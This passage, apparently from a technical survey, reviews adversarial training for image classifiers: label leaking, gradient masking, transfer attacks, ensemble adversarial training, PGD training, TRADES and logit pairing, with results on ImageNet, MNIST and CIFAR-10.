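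| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on clean images. The trained network scored 1.5% under the multi-step attack with the same target, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network. Under the basic iterative method, the trained network scored 23.2%, slightly below the undefended network's 25.9%.

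The two attacks on the least likely class have the same budget and target but search the box differently. Of the images that the trained network classified correctly when clean, the multi-step attack flipped the label of at least 98%. Nearly all of these images therefore still had an adversarial example within the budget, although the network resisted the one-step attack used in training and had low loss at both points that the objective covers. The accuracies alone do not show whether the network had learned to withstand damaging one-step perturbations or had changed its gradient so that a single step no longer found them, which is called gradient masking. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), listed overfitting to the training attack as a key drawback of adversarial training.

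The basic iterative method leaves the undefended network with an accuracy of about 26%, but the other multi-step attack reduces it to almost nothing, so testing with only the basic iterative method would overstate the network's robustness.

The severity of the failure varied by dataset. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained 20-layer networks with the 2016 loss. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the trained network was 60.2% accurate under the basic iterative method, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 16, the trained network was 81.5% accurate under FGSM but 0.0% accurate under the basic iterative method.

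Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples. This took much more computation, did not make the models robust and noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported the first PGD training at ImageNet scale, using 53 workers with one graphics processor each.

Even the one-step version lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%, whereas FGSM training had improved it on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial training acting as a regulariser. It helps a network that overfits a small dataset, but ImageNet networks still make many errors on their own training images, and more regularisation can add to those errors. A deeper network lost 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.8.

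To study size more systematically, they varied the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual number, and measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on perturbed images to accuracy on clean ones. In the adversarially trained networks, this ratio rose with size and approached 1 for one-step attacks at double width. Under multi-step attacks it usually rose too, but never came near 1. When they trained and tested with FGSM, the ratio exceeded 1, meaning that the networks were more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones.

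### Label leaking

The network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16 and 88.7% at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to label leaking. They defined an image's label as leaked if and only if the network correctly classifies the adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. If enough labels leak, accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy.

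A small calculation shows how a perturbation can carry a label. Suppose that a network distinguishes only huskies from malamutes, with scores z_h and z_m and probabilities p_h and p_m. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

- p_m (∇z_m − ∇z_h) if the true label is husky
- p_h (∇z_h − ∇z_m) if the true label is malamute

The probabilities are positive, so these two gradients have opposite signs at every pixel where they are not zero. FGSM adds a pattern of +ε and −ε to the photograph if the label is husky, and subtracts the same pattern if it is malamute. A network that learns to recognise the pattern can give the right answer even when the dog is ambiguous. With a thousand classes the gradient is Σ p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_y, and the last term still depends on the true label y. Kurakin and colleagues believed that one-step methods using the true label change the image so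 simply and predictably that a network can learn to recognise the change.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. Training and testing with the least-likely-class step gave 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% on perturbed ones at ε = 16. This attack computes the perturbation from only the image and the model's weights, so the perturbed image cannot contain information about the true label that the clean image lacks.

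Na and colleagues nevertheless observed higher accuracy on adversarial images than on clean ones on CIFAR-10, even when they generated the adversarial images without the true labels. Leaked label information cannot explain this, so they attributed it to the shape of the loss. In their one-step-trained network, the gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM copy were slightly negatively correlated for perturbation budgets between 1 and 3. Moving further in the original direction then lowers the loss and can raise accuracy. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training, in which case removing the true label would only partly prevent it.

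Label leaking also vanished with multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues presumed that these attacks produce more diverse and less predictable perturbations, because each step depends on the gradient at the point the previous step reached. Later measurements give this explanation mixed support. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) found that perturbations of images from the same class looked more diverse under FGSM training than under PGD training, but that the network's predictions on the perturbed images varied more under PGD training. The paper takes the more varied predictions as evidence that PGD explores a wider range of directions.

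Kurakin and colleagues advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other method that uses the true label. They recommended using the network's predicted label instead, which normally matches the true label on images the network classifies correctly. *PixelDefend* (2017) adopted predicted labels for training as well, along with the random budgets. The 2016 comparison gives some reason for caution about training this way, since a network trained with predicted labels reached only 40.0% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for the undefended network.

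"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also re-examined the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too. Leaking peaked at a budget of 0.3, where 79 of the 10,000 test labels leaked. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks removed, so the error rate on perturbed digits stayed above the error rate on clean digits at all seven budgets tested, from 0.05 to 0.5. Without the leaks, the 17.9% error reported in 2014 for a budget of 0.25 would have been at most 0.8 percentage points higher.

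### Transfer and the hope of indirect protection

Multi-step attacks seemed less threatening if the attacker had no access to the target's weights. Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations of 1,000 images on one network and tested them on others. They used four networks with ordinary training: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initialisations, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. The transfer rate is the share of images misclassified by the target network after the attack, among those that the source network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. The ranges below cover all pairs of networks at ε = 16.

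| Attack | Error on the source network | Transfer rate | Error on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Multi-step, least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attack that fooled its source network most reliably transferred least often. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that multi-step attacks may overfit to the source network's weights. The contrast is weaker in the last column because the basic iterative method fooled its source on more images than FGSM did, so it still caused nearly as many errors on the other networks despite its lower transfer rate. The least-likely-class attack added little threat, because these networks already misclassified about 22% of images without any attack. Transfer also became more common as the perturbation budget grew, which gives an attacker who relies on transfer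 a reason to use larger perturbations.

The adversarially trained network resisted one-step attacks, and the multi-step attacks that defeated it transferred poorly. It seemed reasonable at the time to conclude, as "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" did, that the poor transfer gave "indirect robustness" against attackers without access to the model.

The premise that multi-step attacks transfer poorly turned out to depend on the attack and the source network. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a multi-step attack in which each step follows a decaying sum of all the gradients so far instead of the latest gradient. With Inception v3 as the source, this attack fooled Inception v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for the plain multi-step method, and it still fooled the source every time. The plain method still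 transfers poorly in the benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). At ε = 16, perturbations from a ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 on 17.7% of images with the plain method, 32.8% with FGSM and 81.9% with a later gradient-based attack called GRA.

An attacker can also train a source network in the same way as the target. Na and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, with a target trained on one-step examples. The target's accuracy was 55.8% on multi-step examples made with an undefended network, but 28.5% on those made with a separate network that had the same one-step training.

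The evidence for the other premise, that the trained network resists one-step attacks, also had a gap. Kurakin and colleagues had computed those attacks on the trained network itself, and their transfer tests included only networks with ordinary training. The 2014 MNIST network had already made slightly more errors on transferred perturbations than on those computed on the network itself. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested transferred perturbations on the ImageNet network, and it did not resist them as expected.

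## 2017: how a network learns to weaken its own training attack

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained Inception v3 with two sets of one-step perturbations, both aimed at the least likely class with ε = 16. Perturbations computed on the network itself raised its error rate only from 22.0% on clean images to 26.6%, while those computed on Inception v4, an undefended network with a different architecture, raised it to 36.3%. Having the target's weights should not put an attacker at a disadvantage, since they could still run the attack on Inception v4. The target must therefore have adversarial examples that a single step along its own gradient does not find.

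The white-box test overstated the benefit of adversarial training. An Inception v3 with ordinary training had an error rate of 69.8% under its own one-step perturbations and 43.8% under those from Inception v4. Adversarial training removed about nine tenths of the errors that the white-box attack added to the clean error rate, but only about a third of those that the transfer attack added.

### Gradient masking

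Gradient masking occurs when a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients no longer lead to them. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), where it referred to defences that smooth a model's output in a small neighbourhood of each training point. Later that year, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey, explained why such defences fail. Where the output is flat, the gradient is close to zero and an attacker has no direction to follow, but the label may still change a little further from the image. The attacker can instead compute a transfer attack on a substitute, a separate network that imitates the target but lacks the defence.

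A random forest, which classifies by the votes of many decision trees, is an extreme case because it has no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues trained one with 100 trees that classified 97.1% of clean MNIST digits correctly. When they computed FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 on a neural network, 99% transferred to the forest.

Papernot and colleagues also tested networks trained on FGSM examples. Their attacker saw only the labels that the target gave to chosen inputs, and used them to train a substitute network. When the target had trained with a budget of 0.15 and the attack used 0.3, FGSM examples computed on the target fooled it on 10.1% of MNIST digits, while those computed on the substitute fooled it on 38.5%. When the target had trained with a budget of 0.3, the same attacks fooled it on only 0.9% and 1.3%, respectively. They concluded that training on small perturbations masks gradients,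 but training on larger ones stops the transfer attack.

Later results contradicted the second half of that conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 and attacked it with the same ε. The network misclassified 3.6% of FGSM examples computed on itself and 18.2% of those computed on an undefended network of another design. Their attacker was better equipped because it trained its network on the same data as the target, which may account for much of the difference.

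Masking can arise unintentionally. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) mentions a comparison with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. The paper also treats masking as a matter of degree. This fits the ImageNet network, whose robustness to transferred perturbations did improve, but much less than its measured white-box robustness.

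### Two ways to lower the training loss

FGSM training contains no step meant to hide the gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues had to explain why it would cause masking. They first note that training lowers the loss at the perturbed copy x′ wherever in the box it lies, but that the weights also determine its position, through the gradient. The loss at x′ can therefore fall either because the network learns to classify the damaging points correctly or because its gradient changes so that the attack returns a harmless point.

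The loss on the perturbed copy therefore has at least two very different global minima. At one, the loss is low everywhere in the box, and no adversarial examples remain. At the other, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, the network matches an undefended one except that its gradient points in a harmless direction, so the loss at x′ is close to zero while the worst-case loss in the box stays high.

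Weakening the attack requires a flexible network. In logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst case whatever the weights are, so lowering the loss at x′ also lowers the worst-case loss. A deep network can learn a loss surface that curves near x, and the slope there may then be a poor guide to the loss further out.

The argument shows that a degenerate minimum exists, but not that training will reach it. The weight update treats x′ as fixed, so gradient descent does not directly optimise for a weaker attack. Training can still weaken the attack, because any update that lowers the loss at one corner of the box may also change the gradient at the centre, and no term in the objective corrects this. Once FGSM returns only harmless points, the loss on them is small and hardly affects the weights. Tramèr and colleagues saw signs of this when they doubled the training of their MNIST network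 from six passes through the data to twelve. Its error under transferred FGSM fell only from 18.2% to 15.5%, and its error under its own FGSM barely changed, from 3.6% to 3.8%.

Label leaking also lowers the loss at x′, but it does so because the perturbation reveals the true label to the network. With a masked gradient, the loss is low because the perturbation does little harm. Label leaking cannot explain the ImageNet network's low error rate under steps towards the least likely class, because those steps do not use the true label.

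The 26.6% error rate is for test images, so the network's resistance carried over to new images, but it failed when the attack changed. Ordinary overfitting to the training images therefore doesn't explain the failure either.

Tramèr and colleagues also considered a subtler kind of overfitting, in which the network had become truly robust in the directions its training attack used but stayed vulnerable in the many others. They rejected this explanation because undefended networks, which had never trained on those perturbations, also classified the perturbed examples comparatively well. That suggests the perturbations were weak. The evidence is indirect, since perturbations usually become less effective when transferred to another network.

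### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an image has a single feature, the budget is 1, and a perturbation d gives the loss

- 0.2 − 0.1d, for d up to 0.1
- 0.19 + 2(d − 0.1), for d above 0.1

The loss falls very slightly as d rises from 0 to 0.1, then climbs steeply. At d = 0 the slope is −0.1, so FGSM moves in the negative direction to d = −1, where the loss is 0.3. The maximum loss is 1.99, at the other end of the box, d = 1. With two classes, the predicted label flips once the loss exceeds log 2. This happens for every d above about 0.35, which is nearly a third of the box.

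A second network has a loss of 0.2 − 0.1d across the whole box. Its worst-case loss is 0.3, so its label does not flip anywhere in the box. The two networks have the same clean loss, the same slope at the image and the same loss at the point that FGSM returns. With α = 0.5, the FGSM-regularised loss is 0.25 for both, so training does not favour the robust one. A penalty on the gradient at the image would also be the same for both.

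Starting the attack elsewhere can help:

| Starting point | Slope there | End point | Loss at the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| +0.5 | +2 | +1 | 1.99 |

A start at +0.5 lies beyond the bend, where the slope points towards the maximum, but a start at −0.5 has the same misleading slope as the image itself. More steps don't help an attack that starts at zero, because each small step moves it further in the wrong direction. PGD from a uniformly random point succeeds 45% of the time, and the chance that 20 such starts all fail is about six in a million. A transfer attack succeeds at once if the other network has a positive slope at the image.

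### Inside the ImageNet network

Tramèr and colleagues compared the directions of the one-step and multi-step perturbations, using a measure that equals 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.13 for the undefended Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The single step therefore approximated the multi-step attack poorly even on the undefended model, and after adversarial training the two directions were almost unrelated.

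They also found that adversarial training did not make the gradient vanish, unlike defensive distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's output probabilities. On ImageNet the average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with adversarial training, and on MNIST it fell only from 0.12 to 0.11. The loss surface around the images was therefore not flat. The gradient was large enough for an attack to follow, but it pointed in the wrong direction.

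The longer gradient is also hard to reconcile with the view that FGSM training penalises the gradient's size. A budget of 16 levels is evidently too large for the approximation behind that view. A negative remainder R would produce both a steeper slope at the image and a low loss at x′. The observations match this only loosely, because these gradients are for the true label, whereas the training attack followed the gradient for the least likely class.

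Plots of the loss around individual images show its curvature more directly. Tramèr and colleagues varied an image along two axes, one following the trained network's own gradient signs and the other an adversarial direction taken from an undefended network. The loss curved sharply close to the image, so a linear approximation made there was inaccurate farther away. For MNIST they chose images on which the transfer attack had succeeded, so the plots illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how common it is.

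### R+FGSM: a random step first

If the misleading slope is confined to a small region around the image, an attacker can leave that region before computing a gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built a randomised one-step attack, R+FGSM, on this idea:

x₁ = x + a · sign(z), where z is random normal noise

x′ = x₁ + (ε − a) · sign(∇L(θ, x₁, y)), with the gradient taken at x₁

The first line moves every feature by a, up or down at random. The second takes an ordinary FGSM step of size ε − a from there, so no feature moves by more than ε in total. The random move needs no gradient, so R+FGSM is still a one-step attack. In the ImageNet experiments, a was half of ε and the FGSM step was aimed at the least likely class.

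Adding a random step to the attack raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. A two-step version of the ordinary attack, which computes twice as many gradients, reached only 58.3%. The random step had a much smaller effect on the undefended Inception v3, raising its error rate from 69.8% to 80.0%. On the MNIST network, a random step of only 0.05 out of a budget of 0.3 raised the error rate from 3.6% to 34.1%.

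These results make it hard to attribute the network's earlier success to real robustness against one-step attacks. Using half the perturbation budget for a random step more than doubled the error rate without requiring any more gradients. However, R+FGSM was weaker than plain FGSM as a transfer attack. Examples computed on Inception v4 gave the trained network an error rate of 31.4% with the random step and 36.3% without it.

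### When masking sets in, and where it does not

A network enters this state during training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed a large CIFAR-10 network through FGSM training and compared the loss that FGSM and PGD each achieved with a budget of 8/255. After 4,000 updates, the two attacks raised the average loss by similar amounts. After 60,000, PGD raised it much more than FGSM did. The network's scores on FGSM and multi-step examples began to diverge after about 8,000 updates. Plots of the loss around an image were smooth at first but later showed a sharp bend close to the image.

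In the finished network, the average loss no longer rose steadily with the size of the FGSM step, although it did in a network trained with PGD. So a single step was an adequate training attack for the first few thousand updates, and became a poor one because of how the network changed.

Masking also depends on the architecture. Tramèr and colleagues trained four MNIST designs on their own FGSM examples, then attacked each with twelve transfer attacks, some of them multi-step. For three designs, the worst transfer attack caused a higher error rate than FGSM computed on the network itself (10.8% against 2.2%, 29.3% against 3.7% and 32.5% against 25.5%). For the fourth, it caused a lower one (8.9% against 11.6%). The fourth design had the same training objective and could have reached the same degenerate minimum, but showed no sign of having done so.

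In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue that training on multi-step examples can reach a degenerate minimum too. They trained an MNIST network on PGD examples that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, then attacked it with perturbations limited in Euclidean length instead. Its accuracy was 92.8% under PGD and 0.0% under a second attack, which averages the gradient over random noise around the current point.

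Li and colleagues attribute this to a loss surface so flat near the image that PGD has little slope to follow. This flatness is closer to the masking Papernot and co-authors described than to the bend in the ImageNet network. The result is narrow because the network kept 91.3% accuracy against the new attack under the per-pixel budget used in training, and the team did not observe the effect on CIFAR-10.

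### Ensemble adversarial training

A possible remedy for degenerate minima is to take some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights are fixed, since the network in training cannot affect how harmful those perturbations are. Tramèr and colleagues called this ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, they recommended choosing the source of the perturbations at random from the network being trained and a few networks trained beforehand.

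The method doesn't have to take more computation per batch than ordinary FGSM training. One can compute the perturbations from the fixed networks once, in advance, so only the batches that use the current network require an extra gradient. But training takes longer to converge. On ImageNet it took about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the 2016 network. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder examples.

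They trained two versions of Inception v3, one with two fixed networks and one with three, and also one Inception ResNet v2. They did not use Inception v4 in the training. The table gives error rates at ε = 16 for steps towards the least likely class. The figures come from the first version of the paper, so those for the 2016 network differ by 0.2 points from the ones above.

| Network | Source of training perturbations | Clean images | One step, computed on itself | One step, computed on Inception v4 |
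|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.8% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0% | 26.8% | 36.5% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and two others | 23.6% | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three others | 24.2% | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 51.3% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and others | 20.2% | 25.9% | 24.6% |

With two fixed networks, the error rate under transferred perturbations fell by six points, to about the same level as under the network's own perturbations, closing the tell-tale gap between the two attacks. The error rate on clean images rose slightly. Adding a third fixed network lowered the error rate under transferred perturbations by less than one further point and made the trained network much weaker against its own one-step attack, perhaps because only a quarter of its adversarial training now used such perturbations,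 instead of a third.

The gains on MNIST were less consistent. With one fixed network of the same design, the worst of the twelve transfer attacks caused fewer errors on three of the four designs, with the largest drop from 29.3% to 17.2%. On the fourth, the only one without convolutional layers, the error rate rose from 32.5% to 38.6%.

After the gap closed, the networks were still vulnerable to an attacker who had their weights. Tramèr and colleagues found that white-box multi-step attacks and R+FGSM did about as much damage to them as to networks trained only on their own perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues' report on the 2017 NIPS competition on adversarial attacks and defences describes an entrant who computed perturbations on several networks together and held back three others to test transfer. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was not among those held back, and the attack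 fooled it on 87.4% of images at ε = 16.

Attackers in the competition did not have the defenders' weights, and a network trained with ensemble adversarial training won the first round for defences. But in October 2017 Dong and colleagues computed their momentum attack on six networks at a time and tested it on a seventh that they had held back. The attack fooled adversarially trained networks, including ensemble-trained ones, about 60% of the time. The six source networks included other ensemble-trained networks, which probably helped. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) later described an attack that used only undefended networks to compute its perturbations and fooled eight defences on 82% of images on average.

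The attack in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) had an average success rate above 98.6% on seven networks. The attacker had computed the perturbations on four of these, which were undefended. The other three were ensemble-trained. Even if the attack fooled the four undefended networks every time, its average success rate against the other three must have been at least 96.7%.

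Tramèr and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on MNIST, training on R+FGSM, which escapes the bend near each image and needs no extra networks. The resulting network had only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. The network can weaken this attack in the same way because its weights still determine the gradient at the random starting point. However, later one-step methods with a different random start did far better for part of their training.

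## 2017 to 2019: stronger search during training and other penalties on change

Training on R+FGSM failed because the network could still weaken an attack that computed only one gradient. In the same year, Mądry and colleagues kept the random start but let the attack take many steps, and their networks withstood a wider range of strong attacks than any earlier ones. Other researchers kept the penalty on change from the FGSM-regularised loss but defined change differently. One of these penalties, logit pairing, also turned out to cause gradient masking.

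### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the worst-case loss itself:

min over θ of E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the training. There is no separate term for the clean image, but the box contains that image, so the worst-case loss is never below the clean loss. The degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described does not minimise this objective, because a network with a misleading gradient still has a high worst-case loss. In practice PGD has to stand in for the exact maximum, which is too hard to compute for large networks, so this advantage depends on how close PGD comes to it.

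Each training step runs PGD on the current network, then holds the resulting image fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss there. Danskin's theorem supports holding the image fixed. If the loss is smooth and δ* is its only maximiser in the box, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held constant. FGSM training also holds the perturbed image fixed, but the FGSM point is often not the maximiser, so lowering the loss there may leave the worst-case loss unchanged.

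PGD training does not strictly meet the theorem's conditions either, since networks have kinks and PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that training should almost never land exactly on a kink. A local maximum is also the maximum over some smaller region, and the update still lowers the worst-case loss there. In their experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

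### Why a longer search leaves less room for masking

In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, FGSM reached a loss of 0.3 on both the robust network, whose loss is straight, and the network with a bent loss, which climbs to 1.99 elsewhere in the box. PGD from a uniformly random start reaches 1.99 on the bent network 45% of the time and 0.3 otherwise, so that network's average training loss is 1.06, compared with 0.3 for the robust one. Lowering the training loss now favours the robust network. Mądry and colleagues drew one new random start per image on each pass through the data, so in this example the chance that ten passes all miss the peak is about 0.25%.

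In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues measured how many PGD steps adversarial training needs. They trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of steps, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255, then tested each trained version with a strong attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
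|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 0% | 45.9% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| Clean accuracy | 84.4% | 83.7% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 86.8% |

Robust accuracy jumped from zero to almost its final value when the number of steps rose from two to four. The largest gap between the loss in the box and its linear approximation also shrank, from the order of 10 after training with one or two steps to the order of 0.1 after four or more. The threshold may differ for other networks and budgets, but here four steps were enough to prevent the masking.

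Once the loss is nearly linear, a single step is also a fairly good attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues observed this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, where they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on multi-step adversarial examples. With a budget of 4/255, the network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD before fine-tuning, and 61.0% and 56.9% afterwards.

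Training against a k-step attack requires k gradient computations per image, plus another for the weight update. Training with seven steps therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and FGSM training takes about twice as much.

### What the 100,000 restarts establish

Training with one random start assumes that the starting point matters little. Mądry and colleagues ran the search 100,000 times per image from random starting points and found that the final losses were close together, which supports the assumption for the networks they examined, both with ordinary and with PGD training. The losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

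From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist every attack that relies only on gradients. The runs may have missed isolated peaks, and the evidence does not cover networks trained with other objectives. On the bent network above, for example, the final losses would fall into two groups, at 0.3 and 1.99. Logit pairing later produced real networks on which the starting point mattered a great deal.

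### FGSM training against PGD training

Mądry and colleagues used two residual network architectures on CIFAR-10, a simple one and one with layers ten times wider. They trained a separate copy of each on clean images, FGSM examples and seven-step PGD examples, then attacked all six networks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
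|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD fooled the FGSM-trained networks on every image, yet a test with FGSM alone would rank them far above the PGD-trained networks. They were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. The random first step that had exposed the ImageNet network's weakness made almost no difference here, but a transfer attack revealed more. The wide FGSM-trained network was 95.1% accurate against its own FGSM perturbations and 53.7% accurate against those computed on a separate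 wide network with ordinary training.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, FGSM training again gave no robustness to PGD. The PGD-trained network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM is a reasonable training attack at smaller budgets, because the loss there is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds. This fits what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on one-step examples gained some protection against PGD at a sixth of the usual budget.

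Part of the MNIST network's robustness comes from thresholding the image. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight, so the layer produced three copies of the image with different brightness thresholds. A perturbation has no effect on a pixel that stays below the threshold. Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

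PGD training also needs a large enough network, because the decision boundary must separate whole boxes instead of single points. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD examples they predicted the same class for every image. Larger networks had lower loss on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, the tenfold increase in width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points.

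In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from multi-step training on ImageNet and suggested that their networks were too small. Their attack also lacked PGD's random start. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow credit the random start with making both the attack and the training stronger.

### TRADES: a penalty on changes in the output

PGD training replaces the clean loss with the worst-case loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, returned to a clean loss with a separate penalty. They divided the robust error into the ordinary error on clean inputs and a boundary error, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but for which some perturbation in the box flips the label. Their objective, called TRADES, has a term for each:

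L(x, y) + β · max D( p(x), p(x′) ), over all x′ in the box

where p(x) is the network's output probabilities, D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes D as the KL divergence. With the clean probabilities first, this is Σ pₖ(x) log( pₖ(x) / pₖ(x′) ), which is zero only when the two sets agree.

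The FGSM-regularised loss penalises a change in the model's output only if the change raises the loss for the true label. If a perturbation raises the probability of the true class from 0.6 to 0.9, that loss falls by 0.41, so the objective rewards the change. Label leaking lowers the loss in this way. TRADES penalises the same change because it uses the KL divergence between the two predictions, which is 0.31 with two classes. The TRADES attack also does not use the true label, so its perturbations cannot reveal it.

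TRADES finds x′ by running PGD on the divergence. The search starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the gradient is zero at the clean image, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. A plain FGSM step from there would have no direction to follow.

Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with several other objectives on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD and a budget of 0.031, which is almost 8/255.

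| Penalty or loss | Perturbation in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Size of the input gradient | None | 95.34% | 0% |
| Clean loss plus loss on a perturbed copy | Adversarial | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Loss on a perturbed copy | PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | PGD | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | PGD | 84.92% | 56.61% |

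Penalising a change in the output barely helped when the perturbation was random, so the search matters at least as much as the penalty. The third row is their version of the 2016 loss from Kurakin and colleagues. They say it takes as much computation as TRADES, so they presumably used multi-step perturbations. If so, its score suggests that the original failed because of its weak search, not its clean term.

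TRADES also stayed ahead of PGD training under stronger attacks. Croce and colleagues list 53.08% accuracy for TRADES and 44.04% for PGD training under AutoAttack.

A larger weight β raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. With a smaller network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same change reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

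Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which such a conflict is unavoidable. The inputs lie on a line, and the true class alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. The classifier that follows the intervals makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack. Ordinary images need not resemble this example, since perturbations within a suitable ε should not change the true class.

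### Logit pairing and its refutation

Kannan and colleagues measured change one layer earlier, in the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds to the ordinary adversarial training loss J a penalty on the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its perturbed copy:

J + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where z(x) is the vector of logits. In their main experiments, J covered both clean and PGD-perturbed images, as in the mixed losses of 2014 and 2016. Adversarial training only teaches a network that a cat and its perturbed copy are both cats. Kannan and colleagues hoped that the extra term would also teach it that the copy resembles that particular cat, and so lead it to rely on meaningful features.

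The attack searches for a misclassification rather than for the point where this penalty is largest. On ImageNet, it moves the image towards a chosen wrong class. TRADES, by contrast, maximises the same divergence that it then penalises.

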